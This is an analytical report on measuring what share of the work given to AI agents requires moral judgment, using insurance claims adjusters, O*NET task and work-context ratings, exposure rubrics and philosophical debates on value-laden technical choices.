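# How Much of the Work Given to AI Agents Requires Moral Judgment

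## Tasks, agents and the question being asked

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using software tools. Companies have begun to give them office work that people used to do. Much of that work takes technical skill, the ability to reach a result that someone can check against an existing standard. Some of it also requires moral judgment, which means deciding how to weigh people's interests, rights or claims when rules and facts don't settle the choice. The moral-judgment share is the proportion of automatable work that requires moral judgment, measured by time, wages or some other stated weight.

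Insurance claims adjusters do both sorts of work, often on the same claim. About 356,100 people in the United States worked as adjusters, examiners or investigators in 2024. O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations, lists 29 tasks for them on its page *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators*. They enter payments and new claims into a computer system, and they do rule checking when they verify that settlements follow company practices. They also investigate, evaluate and settle claims, aiming for "fair and prompt disposal of cases" and to contribute to "a reduced loss ratio". The loss ratio is the share of premium income that an insurer pays out in claims, so adjusters have to be fair to claimants while helping to limit what the company pays them.

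In a hypothetical insurance claim for water damage, the policy covers sudden leaks but excludes slow ones, and the plumber's report is consistent with either. Entering the claim is clerical work, and checking that the policy was in force is a lookup. Deciding how much benefit of the doubt to give the claimant requires judgment, because the policy wording and the evidence don't settle whether the leak was sudden.

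### What makes an agent different from a chatbot

A chatbot answers a message, and a person decides what to do with the answer. An adjuster might ask one to draft a letter denying the water claim, read the draft, and then send it, change it or throw it away. An agent gets a goal, such as "process this claim", and works out the steps itself. It opens the file, looks up the policy, writes to the plumber, calculates a payment and issues it. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) similarly defines an agent as a system that can design its own workflow and use software tools to carry out a multi-step task for a user, according to *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review for the program that maintains the database.

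The difference matters for moral judgment because it can change who makes the decision. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter denying a claim has already decided to deny it, or can at least reconsider before sending the letter. An agent may make that decision itself halfway through a long job, in a step that nobody asked about.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists commonly study automation task by task. As Epoch AI's *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation* explains, this approach grew out of an older model that divided workers into low-skilled and high-skilled groups. Whole occupations are also too coarse a unit, because technology has greatly changed the daily work of secretaries and software engineers without eliminating either occupation.

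The task approach treats a job as a bundle of tasks, and automation as machines or software taking over some of them. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compared US job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. Routine tasks fell from 50% to 32% of the total. They made up 65% of the tasks that disappeared, while 76% of the new tasks were abstract.

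Autor and Thompson mainly argue that counting lost tasks can mislead, because the effect depends on which tasks are lost. If an occupation loses its simplest tasks, the remaining work takes more expertise, fewer people can do it, and wages tend to rise. Losing the hardest tasks tends to open the job to more people and hold wages down. Proofreading lost its simplest tasks. Employment of proofreaders fell by 43% between 2000 and 2018, but their relative wages were 15% higher in 2018 than in 1980. Something similar could happen with moral judgment. If an agent takes over only an insurance adjuster's clerical work, such as data entry and policy lookups, the adjuster spends more of the day on disputed claims, and the job becomes more morally demanding.

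Nearly everyone who measures this at scale in the United States uses O*NET, the Labor Department database that supplies the adjuster's task list. It covers more than 900 occupations and describes each one at several levels of detail. The broadest level has 41 general work activities, such as "Resolving Conflicts and Negotiating with Others". Below it are 332 intermediate activities, then about 2,000 detailed work activities that several occupations can share. The most specific level has roughly 19,000 task statements, though the number changes between editions. Each describes in one sentence something that workers in one occupation do. The database also labels tasks as core or supplementary and records how often workers do them.

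Detailed work activities leave out some of the wording of the tasks they summarize. Adjusters' tasks include the phrase about fair disposal of cases, but the word "fair" appears in none of the detailed work activities on the same page, where the nearest entries are "Negotiate agreements to resolve disputes" and "Implement financial decisions". A researcher who scored only the detailed activities would have less evidence of whether the job requires moral judgment. The entries also become outdated. According to O*NET OnLine's *Updates*, the adjusters' task list comes from a 2022 survey of people in the job, before agents were doing any of it.

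Not all 19,000 tasks are candidates for an agent. *Future of Work with AI Agents* started with 18,796 task statements and kept those that a worker could finish on a computer, that belong to occupations that mainly use computers, and that come up more than once a month. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to apply the first two criteria. This left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations, about 11% of the original list. The filter is a reasonable first approximation of agentic work, but it excludes computer tasks in occupations that don't mainly use computers. It also excludes rare tasks, some of which, such as handling a contested dismissal, are presumably among the more morally serious.

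### What exposure measures

Most published figures on AI and work are figures for exposure, a measure of how far AI could speed up or perform a task. The best-known rubric comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They asked whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering its quality. Raters chose between three main labels:

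- **E0, no exposure:** the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chat interface alone can halve the time.
- **E2, exposure with added software:** the chat interface alone cannot halve the time, but software built on top of the model could.

Each occupation then gets three scores based on these labels. The low score, α, is the proportion of tasks labeled E1. The middle score, β, is E1 + 0.5 × E2, which gives half credit to tasks for which somebody still has to build the software. The high score, ζ, is E1 + E2.

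Using the rubric, human annotators put 15% of tasks at E1 and GPT-4 put 14% there. With E2 counted in full, the figures rose to 47% and 56%. On the middle score, about 80% of US workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of tasks were exposed, and about 19% were in occupations where more than half were. These figures don't forecast job losses, because exposure covers a tool that helps an adjuster write letters faster as well as one that replaces the adjuster.

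Under the full rubric, raters had to assume that software built on the model could not make decisions that might affect someone's livelihood, such as hiring or grading. The model could still make recommendations, but if part of a task involved gathering inputs for a final decision, the correct label was E0. Some tasks therefore count as unexposed whatever the model is able to do, and they are the sort of task likely to require moral judgment. Anyone who uses the exposed tasks as a stand-in for automatable work, and then asks how many of them need moral judgment, will probably get a figure that is too low.

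Eloundou and colleagues noticed that human raters and GPT-4 also tended to get stuck near this line, on tasks where a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgment or empathy, such as making decisions and counseling. They also acknowledged that if jobs do not really break down into tasks, most of the analysis fails. Putka and colleagues raise a related objection from industrial psychology. They argue that doing a job well includes behavior that no task list captures, and that studies that look only at tasks may have overstated how much of a job AI can do.

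### From 2% of tasks to most text-based tasks

A later version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science* in 2024, estimated that LLMs with simple interfaces affect over half the tasks in roughly 1.8% of jobs. With current and likely future software, the share rises to just over 46%. The article also reported a figure close to 1.8%, but for tasks that could be fully automated rather than jobs affected. In an exploratory exercise, GPT-4 sorted tasks into five levels of automation and rated only 1.86% of them as possible for LLMs with added software to complete without human oversight. The team did not validate those ratings against human ones, and they reflect a 2023 model's assessment of the technology available at the time.

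Direct tests have since replaced some of the guesswork. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic examples of more than 6,000 O*NET tasks that consist at least partly of text, gave them to 41 models, and had people with experience in the job grade the results on a nine-point scale. A grade of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work with no edits. Across all the models, 60% of the responses reached that level, and 27% were better than an average worker's. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' share of acceptable responses rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Extending the trend by a year or so gives about 80% for late 2026.

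A task that took ten times as long was only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to succeed. Success rates varied more by kind of work, from a low of 49.8% for legal tasks to a high of 69% for the text-based side of installation, maintenance and repair.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 1.86%. Mertens and colleagues left out tasks where an LLM offered little help, and they graded written responses, which are weaker evidence about an agent that has to handle an insurance claim from the first phone call to the payment. An agent can look things up and correct itself, which should help, but it can also carry an early mistake through every later step. The grading standard can also miss unfairness, because a manager at an insurance company might accept a denial letter without edits even though it could be unfair to the person who receives it.

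A system that can do a task well may also still need oversight. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) includes a scale from T0, no automation, to T4, full automation. At T3, a system can do 80–100% of a task at high quality, but a person must still oversee it because of liability, safety, stakeholder expectations or the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. At T4, the system does the whole task, oversight is not routinely needed, and humans are not liable for its errors. Moral judgment is not listed as a reason for keeping a task at T3. Liability or trust would cover some of it, but none of the listed reasons obviously covers an unfair decision that is lawful and that no one complains about.

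### Why the share matters

Close oversight means a person reviews an agent's individual decisions before they take effect. This is slow and uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. If few decisions need moral judgment and they are easy to pick out, an insurer could send those to a person and check the rest lightly.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a week on insurance claims, and 30 of them call for moral judgment. If all 30 are settlement offers in disputed cases, the insurer can have the software wait for an adjuster before making any such offer. But the 30 might be spread through work that looks technical. For example, one of the adjuster's tasks in O*NET is to refer questionable claims for investigation. This looks like routing paperwork, but deciding which claims are questionable puts some claimants through weeks of scrutiny and spares others. Deciding how hard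 to press someone for a missing receipt can have the same effect. The share of moral decisions is 3% in both cases, but in the second a reviewer might have to read most of the 1,000 to find the 30.

If a large share of the work required moral judgment, people would have to do or review much of it themselves, even if the moral decisions were easy to identify. An insurer needs to know both how large that share is and how easily it can be separated from the rest of the work, and a single percentage measures only its size.

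There seems to be no published figure for the share of AI agents' work that requires moral judgment. Putka and colleagues reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used O*NET data, and sorted them by what they measured: exposure, automation, augmentation (AI helping a worker do a task) and actual use. They describe none of the 19 as a measure of moral judgment. One of the closer ones, by Agarwal and colleagues, had a Google model score about 3,500 tasks on 35 features, including the complexity of the choices involved. Complexity is a different property, though, since picking a software vendor can be complicated without putting anyone's rights at stake.

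## Deciding what counts as moral judgment

Counting the tasks that require moral judgment means labeling thousands of task statements. This takes several coders, who may be people or language models, and they all need to apply the same rule. Even coders who agree on the definition of moral judgment can disagree about whether a particular task involves any.

The test below breaks that definition into three questions. It is new to this report, so there are no figures yet for how often coders using it would agree.

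1. Once the worker has the facts and has applied the rules, is more than one option still open?
2. Do the open options affect people's interests, rights or claims differently?
3. Does choosing between them mean ranking those claims, so that one person's counts for more and another's for less?

A task requires moral judgment if the answer to all three questions is yes. The water-damage claim meets this test. The plumber's report leaves the adjuster free to pay or refuse. Paying helps the claimant, while refusing protects the insurer and, indirectly, the customers whose premiums fund the payout. To choose, the adjuster has to decide how much benefit of the doubt to give the claimant at the expense of the insurer and its customers.

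Almost any choice affects somebody, though. An office manager who buys paper from one supplier disappoints another. To avoid counting every choice, coders should include an effect only if the person affected could reasonably complain that the decision-maker had ignored their interests. That standard is vague, and coders will probably disagree about it often.

The question about ranking is needed because options can affect people differently without putting their interests in conflict. If one repair firm does better work than another for less money, the homeowner and the insurer both gain from hiring it. The seriousness of a mistake does not affect whether a decision counts as moral judgment. A nurse who miscalculates a dose could kill a patient, but calculating the right dose is still arithmetic.

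### Four kinds of work

The test helps to sort work into four kinds.

| Kind of work | How the test comes out | Example from an insurance office |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | An existing standard settles the answer | Calculating a payment from the policy's terms |
| Discretion without moral stakes | Several options are open, but there are no claims to rank | Choosing the layout of a monthly report, or which product to advertise first |
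| Compliance with moral rules | A rule that protects people settles the answer | Passing a relative's claim to a colleague because a conflict-of-interest rule requires it |
| Moral judgment | All three answers are yes | Deciding how much benefit of the doubt to give a claimant |

Technical work and compliance both leave the worker no open choice, so a coder classifying tasks has to tell them apart by looking at what the rules are for. A conflict-of-interest rule, for example, exists to make sure claimants are treated fairly, so following it matters morally even though the worker has nothing to decide.

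An employer can turn moral judgment into compliance by writing a rule. Suppose the insurer requires adjusters to treat every ambiguous leak as sudden. The adjuster no longer has a choice to make, because a manager has already made it for all future claims. The same O*NET task could therefore require moral judgment at one company and none at another.

Instructions to agents can have this effect too. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026), a study of the instructions developers write for coding agents, found that fairness mostly appears as engineering tasks, such as sending all visible text through a translation function, which an agent can do without deciding what anyone is owed. Other instructions leave choices open but require the agent to report its judgment calls, such as which items it filtered out, so the user can override them.

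### AI as rule-checker and as moral decider

People seem to react differently to AI enforcing a moral rule and AI deciding what the rule should be. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) compared the two roles in the last of its five experiments. In it, 302 US residents imagined a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labor out of its supply chain. About half read that the company had adopted outside labor standards and needed someone to enforce them. The rest read that it had no such standards and needed someone to define them.

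Participants then moved a slider to show whether they thought an AI called Evalu8 or a human called Everett would produce more ethical outcomes, with 100 as the strongest preference for the AI. The average was 46.9 for enforcing standards and 34.5 for defining them. Both figures are on the human side of the midpoint, so on average participants preferred the human for both tasks, but less strongly for enforcing standards.

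In the other four experiments, participants responded more favorably to AI. In each, separate groups read about an AI or a human checking that a company followed ethical rules. Intentions to buy athletic shoes averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with the human. For a bank, a combined score for approval and willingness to become a customer was 5.24 with the AI and 4.21 with the human. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people suspect humans of ulterior motives. Participants in the bank experiment rated those motives at 4.36 for the human and 3.02 for the AI.

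They tested this explanation by telling some participants that the checker, human or AI, had previously put money ahead of ethics. They expected the AI's advantage to disappear, but it barely changed, at 0.30 points with the warning and 0.32 without. This may be because participants still suspected the human more, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The scenarios also emphasized that lax enforcement was profitable, so a human checker may have looked worse than an independent inspector would.

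### Prediction and judgment

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide decisions differently in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They separate prediction, which uses known information to fill in what is missing, from judgment, which means working out how good or bad each result would be. In one of their examples, a bank has to approve or refuse a card payment that may be fraudulent. Software can estimate the probability of fraud, but the bank still has to know the cost of turning away an honest customer and of letting a thief through.

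More formally, a decision-maker chooses an action x without knowing the true state of the world, θ. The payoff is u(x, θ), and a prediction s changes the probabilities of the possible states to F(θ | s). The best action is the x that maximizes the expected payoff:

∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Standard decision theory takes the payoff function as known. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that people have to discover it, which takes time and effort, and they call that process judgment. In their baseline model, improving either prediction or judgment makes the other more valuable, as long as judgment isn't too difficult.

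Predicting fraud isn't enough to decide whether to refuse a payment, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 and approving a fraud costs it $200. If p is the probability of fraud, refusing is better when 200p is greater than 20(1 − p), which happens once p passes about 9%. If refusing an honest customer costs only $5, the threshold drops to about 2.4%. The bank would therefore approve a payment with a 5% chance of fraud in the first case and refuse it in the second.

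Whether estimating the $20 involves moral judgment depends on what it covers. If it is the business the bank expects to lose, estimating it is commercial work. But the customer may be stranded at a gas station with no other way to pay, and once the bank asks how much that person's trouble should count against its own losses, it has to rank claims. The payoff can then be written as a weighted sum, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ and so on, where each u is what happens to one person and each w is how much that counts. Estimating each u can be a factual question, while choosing the weights is a moral one. The formula suits interests better than rights, since many people think a right should rule some options out altogether.

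The economists' notion of judgment is therefore wider than moral judgment. A later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), splits it into opportunity judgment, the ability to spot chances to start or improve something, and payoff judgment, the ability to know which action suits a given situation. A product designer who notices a way to improve a design is using opportunity judgment. A physician who knows which treatment fits a diagnosis is using payoff judgment. Neither has to put one person's claims above another's. O*NET OnLine's definition of the skill "Judgment and Decision Making" is about as broad and covers weighing the costs and benefits of possible actions. A count based on either definition would include a lot of technical work and ordinary discretion.

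The 2019 model also assumes that only humans can exercise judgment, on the grounds that AI had no way to work out what people value. Agrawal was still making a similar point six years later in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), an interview that discusses the view that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite position, arguing that machines increasingly learn which action suits which situation and that the lasting constraint is people's capacity to verify the results.

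Language models already make choices that depend on values. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared six models with human crowdworkers on 30 everyday tasks. All six models made significantly different value-related choices from the humans on 21 of the tasks, and the models differed significantly from one another on 27. The tasks were fairly low-stakes, and a value can shape the choice of a recipe without raising a moral question. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only people weigh values, though they don't settle whether only people should.

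### Needing moral judgment and needing a human

The economist Daniel Susskind argues that some work could remain for people even if machines could do every economically useful task more productively. One reason he gives, which he calls "moral limits", is that many people believe a human ought to make the decision in tasks such as sentencing a criminal or firing a weapon. He distinguishes this belief from a preference. Someone may want coffee brewed by hand without thinking it wrong for a machine to make it.

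Some people defend these limits by arguing that humans have a capacity for moral judgment that a machine could only imitate. Others argue that only a human can take responsibility for the decision, or that there is a kind of solidarity when one human being judges another. These arguments are about how the decision is made, so evidence that software produces better criminal sentences doesn't answer them.

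Other arguments for using a human do depend on results. One is that a human can explain a decision. Susskind doubts that this advantage will last, because a doctor pressed to explain a diagnosis soon falls back on instinct and experience, and machines might eventually provide better explanations. He concludes that if outcomes count at all, some level of machine performance must outweigh the case for a human. Only someone who gives outcomes no weight can insist on a human indefinitely, and he expects even those people to find this harder as machines improve.

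That conclusion is a little too strong, because some outcomes have limited room to improve. Suppose someone values having a human judge at 10 points, and perfect sentencing would be worth only 6 points more than a competent judge's sentencing. That person can consistently keep the judge while still caring about outcomes. Susskind's point is stronger in medicine, where better diagnosis could save many lives, than in tasks where people can't agree on what a better outcome would be.

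His argument is about who should decide, whereas the three-question test is about the kind of decision being made. A couple may insist that a person conduct their wedding, although the ceremony takes little moral judgment. An insurer might let an AI agent settle disputed claims, which takes a good deal of moral judgment, and the claimants might not mind. So neither the share of work that has to stay with people nor public objections to AI in certain jobs can measure how much work requires moral judgment.

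### Can technical and moral work be separated?

The test relies on a boundary between technical and moral work, and some philosophers doubt that there is one. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The bank's 9% threshold for fraud likewise depends on how bad the mistakes would be.

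Values can also influence research before anyone reaches a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes Heather Douglas's work on experiments that exposed rats to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers had to classify tissue samples as benign or cancerous, though experts often disagreed on the classification, and to estimate the effects of low doses from those of high doses. Each choice could make the danger to the public look larger or smaller.

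Similar arguments exist about software. *Making Intelligence* (2022) argues that ethical values affect the design of benchmarks, the standard tests for machine-learning systems, including which tasks are chosen and what counts as a valid test. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that the technical choices in building an algorithm are value-laden in general. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) raises a similar concern about coding agents. An agent may pick a default setting that has moral consequences, while a developer reviewing the change sees only code.

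The usual reply is to move the value judgment somewhere else. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Rudner had already rejected this idea, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has accepted the hypothesis that 60% is correct. More recently, Gregor Betz argued that scientists can avoid most such value judgments by stating their uncertainty carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doesn't deal with choices made earlier in the research.

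Jeffrey's solution suits a forecasting tool better than it suits an agent. A tool can report a 60% chance that the leak was sudden and stop there, but an agent processing the claim has to pay it, refuse it or pass it to someone.

Isaac Levi's reply, from 1960, is more useful for labeling tasks. He observed that scientists follow the standards of their profession, such as rejecting a hypothesis when a test result passes the 5% significance level. That standard may contain a value judgment, but individual scientists don't make it again each time they apply the standard. Similarly, an adjuster or agent who applies the insurer's rule about ambiguous leaks isn't ranking people's claims, because whoever set the rule already did that.

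"Value-laden" is also a broader term than "moral". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* is largely about cognitive values, the qualities that make for good science. Using resources sparingly is a value, but it doesn't necessarily involve a conflict between different people's claims.

Coders can separate work that requires moral judgment from work that doesn't well enough for a rough count, provided they label the choice the worker faces and ignore the values built into the rules. Setting a metric, threshold or default counts as moral judgment when it is left to the worker and the choice affects who is harmed by errors. For example, an agent with no set deadline may have to decide how long to wait for a missing document before closing a claim. A short wait saves staff time but penalizes claimants who are ill or slow with paperwork. Task statements rarely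 include that much detail, so a count based on them would probably miss many small decisions like this.

### Labeling four real tasks

One task that O*NET OnLine lists for acute care nurses is diagnosing "conditions that could result in rapid physiological deterioration". This is mainly technical work, because the patient either has the condition or doesn't, and later tests can often show whether the nurse was right. A coder persuaded by Rudner might object that the nurse must also decide how much evidence justifies raising the alarm, since a false alarm takes staff away from other patients. That objection is weaker in a hospital with a fixed protocol for when to call for help.

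The other three tasks are from O*NET's list for judges, which Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016) used in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* to study which parts of a job computers could take over. In "Perform wedding ceremonies", the judge can choose the tone and some of the words, which is discretion without moral stakes. A coder might disagree if they imagine that the judge could refuse to marry a couple, but whether to perform a ceremony is a different decision from how to conduct it.

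Judges also monitor proceedings to make sure everyone follows the rules. This is compliance, because the rules protect people's right to a fair hearing and the judge is there to uphold them. Coders could reasonably disagree about how to classify the judge's response to a breach. If one side misses a deadline by an hour, it may lose its case if the judge enforces the rule, but relaxing the rule may be unfair to the other side. One coder would treat this decision as part of monitoring, and another would assign it to a separate task on the list, ruling on evidence.

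Sentencing is the clearest case of moral judgment, but the wording of the task could lead a coder to classify it as compliance. According to *Judges, Magistrate Judges, & Magistrates*, a page on O*NET's sister site My Next Move, judges sentence defendants "according to applicable government statutes". This is compliance when the law fixes a single penalty, but if the law allows a range, the judge has to weigh the harm to the victim, the defendant's future and public safety. The task statement doesn't indicate how often each situation comes up.

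Disagreements like these can change the result considerably. Brandes and Wattenhofer estimated each task's share of a judge's job from how often judges do it. Sentencing made up 4.0%, custody and access disputes 6.3%, divorces and the division of assets 4.7%, and awarding damages 3.8%. If coders counted only those four tasks as moral judgment, it would make up 18.8% of the job. Also counting monitoring proceedings, which takes up another 8.0%, would raise the share to 26.8%.

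## What occupational ratings already say about discretion and responsibility

Labeling thousands of tasks is slow, so a researcher might first try the ratings that O*NET already publishes. Besides listing tasks, the database describes working conditions, including how much workers decide for themselves and how serious their mistakes could be. None of these ratings measures moral judgment, but several are close enough to combine into a rough proxy.

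### The closest ratings

Five of the six closest items are in a group called work context, which workers rate from 1 to 5. The table gives their current O*NET names and the question wording from a version of the U.S. Department of Labor's *Work Context Questionnaire* approved for use until September 2018. The sixth, integrity, is one of 21 work styles, which are personality tendencies that can affect how well someone does a job.

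| Item | Wording | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to Make Decisions | "how much freedom do you have to make decisions without supervision?" | No freedom to a lot of freedom |
| Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results | "what results do your decisions usually have on other people", or on the employer's image, reputation or finances | No results to very important results |
| Frequency of Decision Making | "how often do your decisions affect other people", or the employer's image, reputation or finances | Never to every day |
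| Consequence of Error | "How serious a mistake can you make", if you can't easily correct it | Not serious at all to extremely serious |
| Health and Safety of Other Workers | "How responsible are you for the health and safety of other workers" | No responsibility to very high responsibility |
| Integrity | "A tendency to be honest and ethical at work" | −3 (very detrimental) to +3 (very beneficial) |

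The impact and frequency items mix effects on people with effects on the employer. A purchasing manager who could lose the company a lot of money may score as high as a caseworker who could stop someone's benefits. The safety item covers only other workers, so a nurse's responsibility for patients doesn't count toward it.

The integrity rating measures how much honest and ethical behavior helps someone do a job. It seems the most relevant rating because its definition includes the word "ethical", but it doesn't measure how often a job presents an open moral choice. A cashier needs integrity to avoid stealing from the till, but whether to steal is not a difficult question. Integrity is also useful in most kinds of work. It averages 1.79 across occupations, behind only dependability and attention to detail, according to Singulariki's *The traits work runs on*, part of an unofficial website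 that compiles O*NET data.

O*NET also rates occupations on general work activities, a few of which involve evaluation. In O*NET's *Browse by Work Activities*, "Judging the Qualities of Objects, Services, or People" covers both grading lumber and assessing a job applicant. Another activity, checking compliance with standards, involves "individual judgment", but only about whether something meets a rule. These ratings could be a useful comparison for scores based on task descriptions, but they are too broad to replace those scores.

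### Who supplies the ratings

Most of the work-context ratings come from people who do the job. For claims adjusters, O*NET OnLine dates both these ratings and the task list to 2022. Analysts rated the skills and abilities in the same year. O*NET also collects data from occupational experts, who know an occupation well enough to answer questions about it.

O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists new work-context data for 177 occupations and new task ratings for 205 in the newest release, 31.0, from August 2026. The three releases before it, from December 2025 to May 2026, added no new work-context ratings. O*NET's *Work Context* lists 911 rated occupations, so at 177 a year, each would be updated about every five years. An insurer can decide overnight that its adjusters may no longer approve large payments, and the ratings might not reflect that for years.

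O*NET plans to expand work context from 57 items to 81 in a future release. The new topics it names include remote work, electronic monitoring and workload, but not ethical conflict.

The integrity ratings were produced differently, partly by a language model. Putka, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings*, wanted to keep work styles up to date without repeatedly surveying workers, experts or analysts. They had specialists in workplace personality rate a sample of occupations and compared several other rating methods against those ratings. In the method they chose, a language model rates an occupation using the information O*NET publishes about it. The December 2025 release used this method, combined with expert judgment, for 891 occupations. Agreement between the integrity ratings and a language model's moral-judgment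 scores is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right, since both models may have interpreted the same descriptions in the same way.

### Building a proxy

A simple proxy needs only four of these items: freedom, impact, frequency and consequence of error.

All four items run from 1 to 5, but occupations are more spread out on some than on others. Freedom ratings go from 2.36 to 5.00, while error ratings go from 1.33 to 4.97. To give the items similar weight, a researcher can rescale each rating x by the lowest and highest ratings any occupation received:

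scaled score = 100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lowest-rated occupation gets 0 and the highest gets 100. Reactor operators, for example, have a freedom rating of 3.03, so their scaled score is 100 × (3.03 − 2.36) / (5.00 − 2.36), or about 25. The proxy is the average of an occupation's four scaled scores.

The worked example below uses ratings from Singulariki's pages *Freedom to Make Decisions*, *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results*, *Frequency of Decision Making* and *Consequence of Error*, and from its profile of *Nuclear Power Reactor Operators*. These ratings come from release 30.3, so the August update may have changed some of them. Scaled scores are in parentheses.

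| Item | Family medicine physicians | Nuclear power reactor operators | Poets, lyricists and creative writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 4.98 (99) | 3.03 (25) | 4.6 (85) |
| Impact | 4.99 (100) | 4.5 (84) | 2.27 (10) |
| Frequency | 5.00 (100) | 4.3 (80) | 1.86 (11) |
| Consequence of error | 4.97 (100) | 4.61 (90) | 1.57 (7) |
| **Proxy** | **100** | **70** | **28** |

The physicians' score is 99.8 before rounding, close to the proxy's maximum. The method of rescaling doesn't change the order. O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* describes a conversion to a 0–100 range that accounts for each scale's minimum and maximum. Rescaling the four items from 1–5 this way gives scores of 100, 78 and 39.

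Averaging is harder to defend, because it lets a high rating on one item make up for a low rating on another. Moral judgment requires both an open choice and an effect on people, so a job with plenty of one and none of the other shouldn't score well. Multiplying the freedom and impact scores and dividing by 100 reflects that requirement better. It gives physicians 99, reactor operators 21 and writers 9. The operators still rank second, but their score falls from fairly near the top to fairly near the bottom.

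SHRM's *Jobs at Risk* (2025), from the US association for human resources professionals, used a single work-context item, "How automated is your current job?", as a proxy for automation risk. SHRM assumed that workers in highly automated jobs face a high risk of displacement and workers in completely automated jobs a very high one. By this measure, the two groups made up 12.6% of US employment.

SHRM acknowledged that the assumption can fail. About two-thirds of airline pilots in the data called their job highly automated, but law and passengers' preferences will probably protect them for some time. Some answers are also hard to take literally. For example, 34.5% of travel agents said their job was completely automated, even though they were still doing it.

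### Freedom and serious mistakes without moral judgment

Carpet installers and psychiatrists have the same freedom rating, 4.87. An installer can decide where to start and where to put the seams, usually without weighing one person's claims against another's. A psychiatrist may have to decide whether to hospitalize someone against their will. The survey question is about working without supervision, which is common in both occupations.

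Consequence of error has a similar weakness. Reactor operators are rated 4.61, among the highest of all occupations, but much of their work consists of following procedures. O*NET's *Nuclear Power Reactor Operators* lists tasks such as carrying out start-up and shut-down procedures, reporting malfunctions, and directing other operators in an emergency according to written procedures. A mistake could be disastrous, but someone has usually worked out the right action in advance. Removing the error item from the average lowers their score only from 70 to 63, because technical decisions can also have important and frequent effects on other people.

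The opposite problem affects substitute teachers, who have the lowest error rating of any occupation, 1.33. A substitute still has to decide how much of a lesson to spend on one disruptive child at the expense of the others. A mistake in such a decision would rarely be both serious and hard to correct, but the decision involves ranking people's claims.

On frequency of decision making, Singulariki lists bicycle repairers at 4.97, above claims adjusters at 4.86 and administrative law judges at 4.85. A badly fitted brake can injure someone, but few people would conclude that bicycle repair involves more moral judgment than deciding legal cases. Small samples may explain some of these surprising rankings. O*NET publishes the sample size and margin of error for its ratings and flags the imprecise ones, so anyone ranking occupations should check this information first.

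Software developers are a more important case, because companies already give coding work to agents. Developers have an impact rating of only 2.55 and a frequency rating of 2.42, so by this proxy their work would involve little moral judgment. Yet a developer may choose the default setting that determines whose application a system rejects. Developers may rate their impact as low partly because they rarely meet the people affected.

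Using another country's data wouldn't necessarily help. ESDC's *Work Context*, from Canada's employment department, defines freedom to make decisions, frequency of decision making and consequence of error in almost the same terms as O*NET. The US questionnaire has an item on how often "conflict situations" arise, and 46% of claims adjusters answered "Every day", but conflict doesn't always require judgment, since a claimant can be angry about a payment whose exact amount is fixed by the policy. A more useful question would be how often workers have to put one person's interests ahead of another's when the rules don't tell them which to choose.

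### One rating for a whole job

The biggest problem, which better questions would not fix, is that each rating describes an entire occupation. In the Labor Department's questionnaire for registered nurses, for example, nurses answer the question about freedom once, for their job as a whole. They then say whether each task on a list is relevant, how often they do it (from once a year or less to hourly or more), and how important it is.

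The list includes keeping accurate records, stocking supplies, modifying treatment plans and supervising less skilled staff. A nurse might have almost no freedom in the first two and a good deal in the others, but the form has nowhere to record that. The importance rating doesn't capture this difference, because it measures how much a task matters to job performance. Keeping accurate records, for example, is very important in nursing but seldom involves a moral choice.

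Claims adjusters' ratings also describe the whole job rather than its individual tasks. On O*NET OnLine, 57% of adjusters report a lot of freedom, 72% say their decisions have very important results, and 93% report making decisions every day that affect others or the company. The job includes both settling disputed claims and typing payments into a computer. If a researcher gave every task its occupation's score, the typing would rate as high on discretion and responsibility as the settlements.

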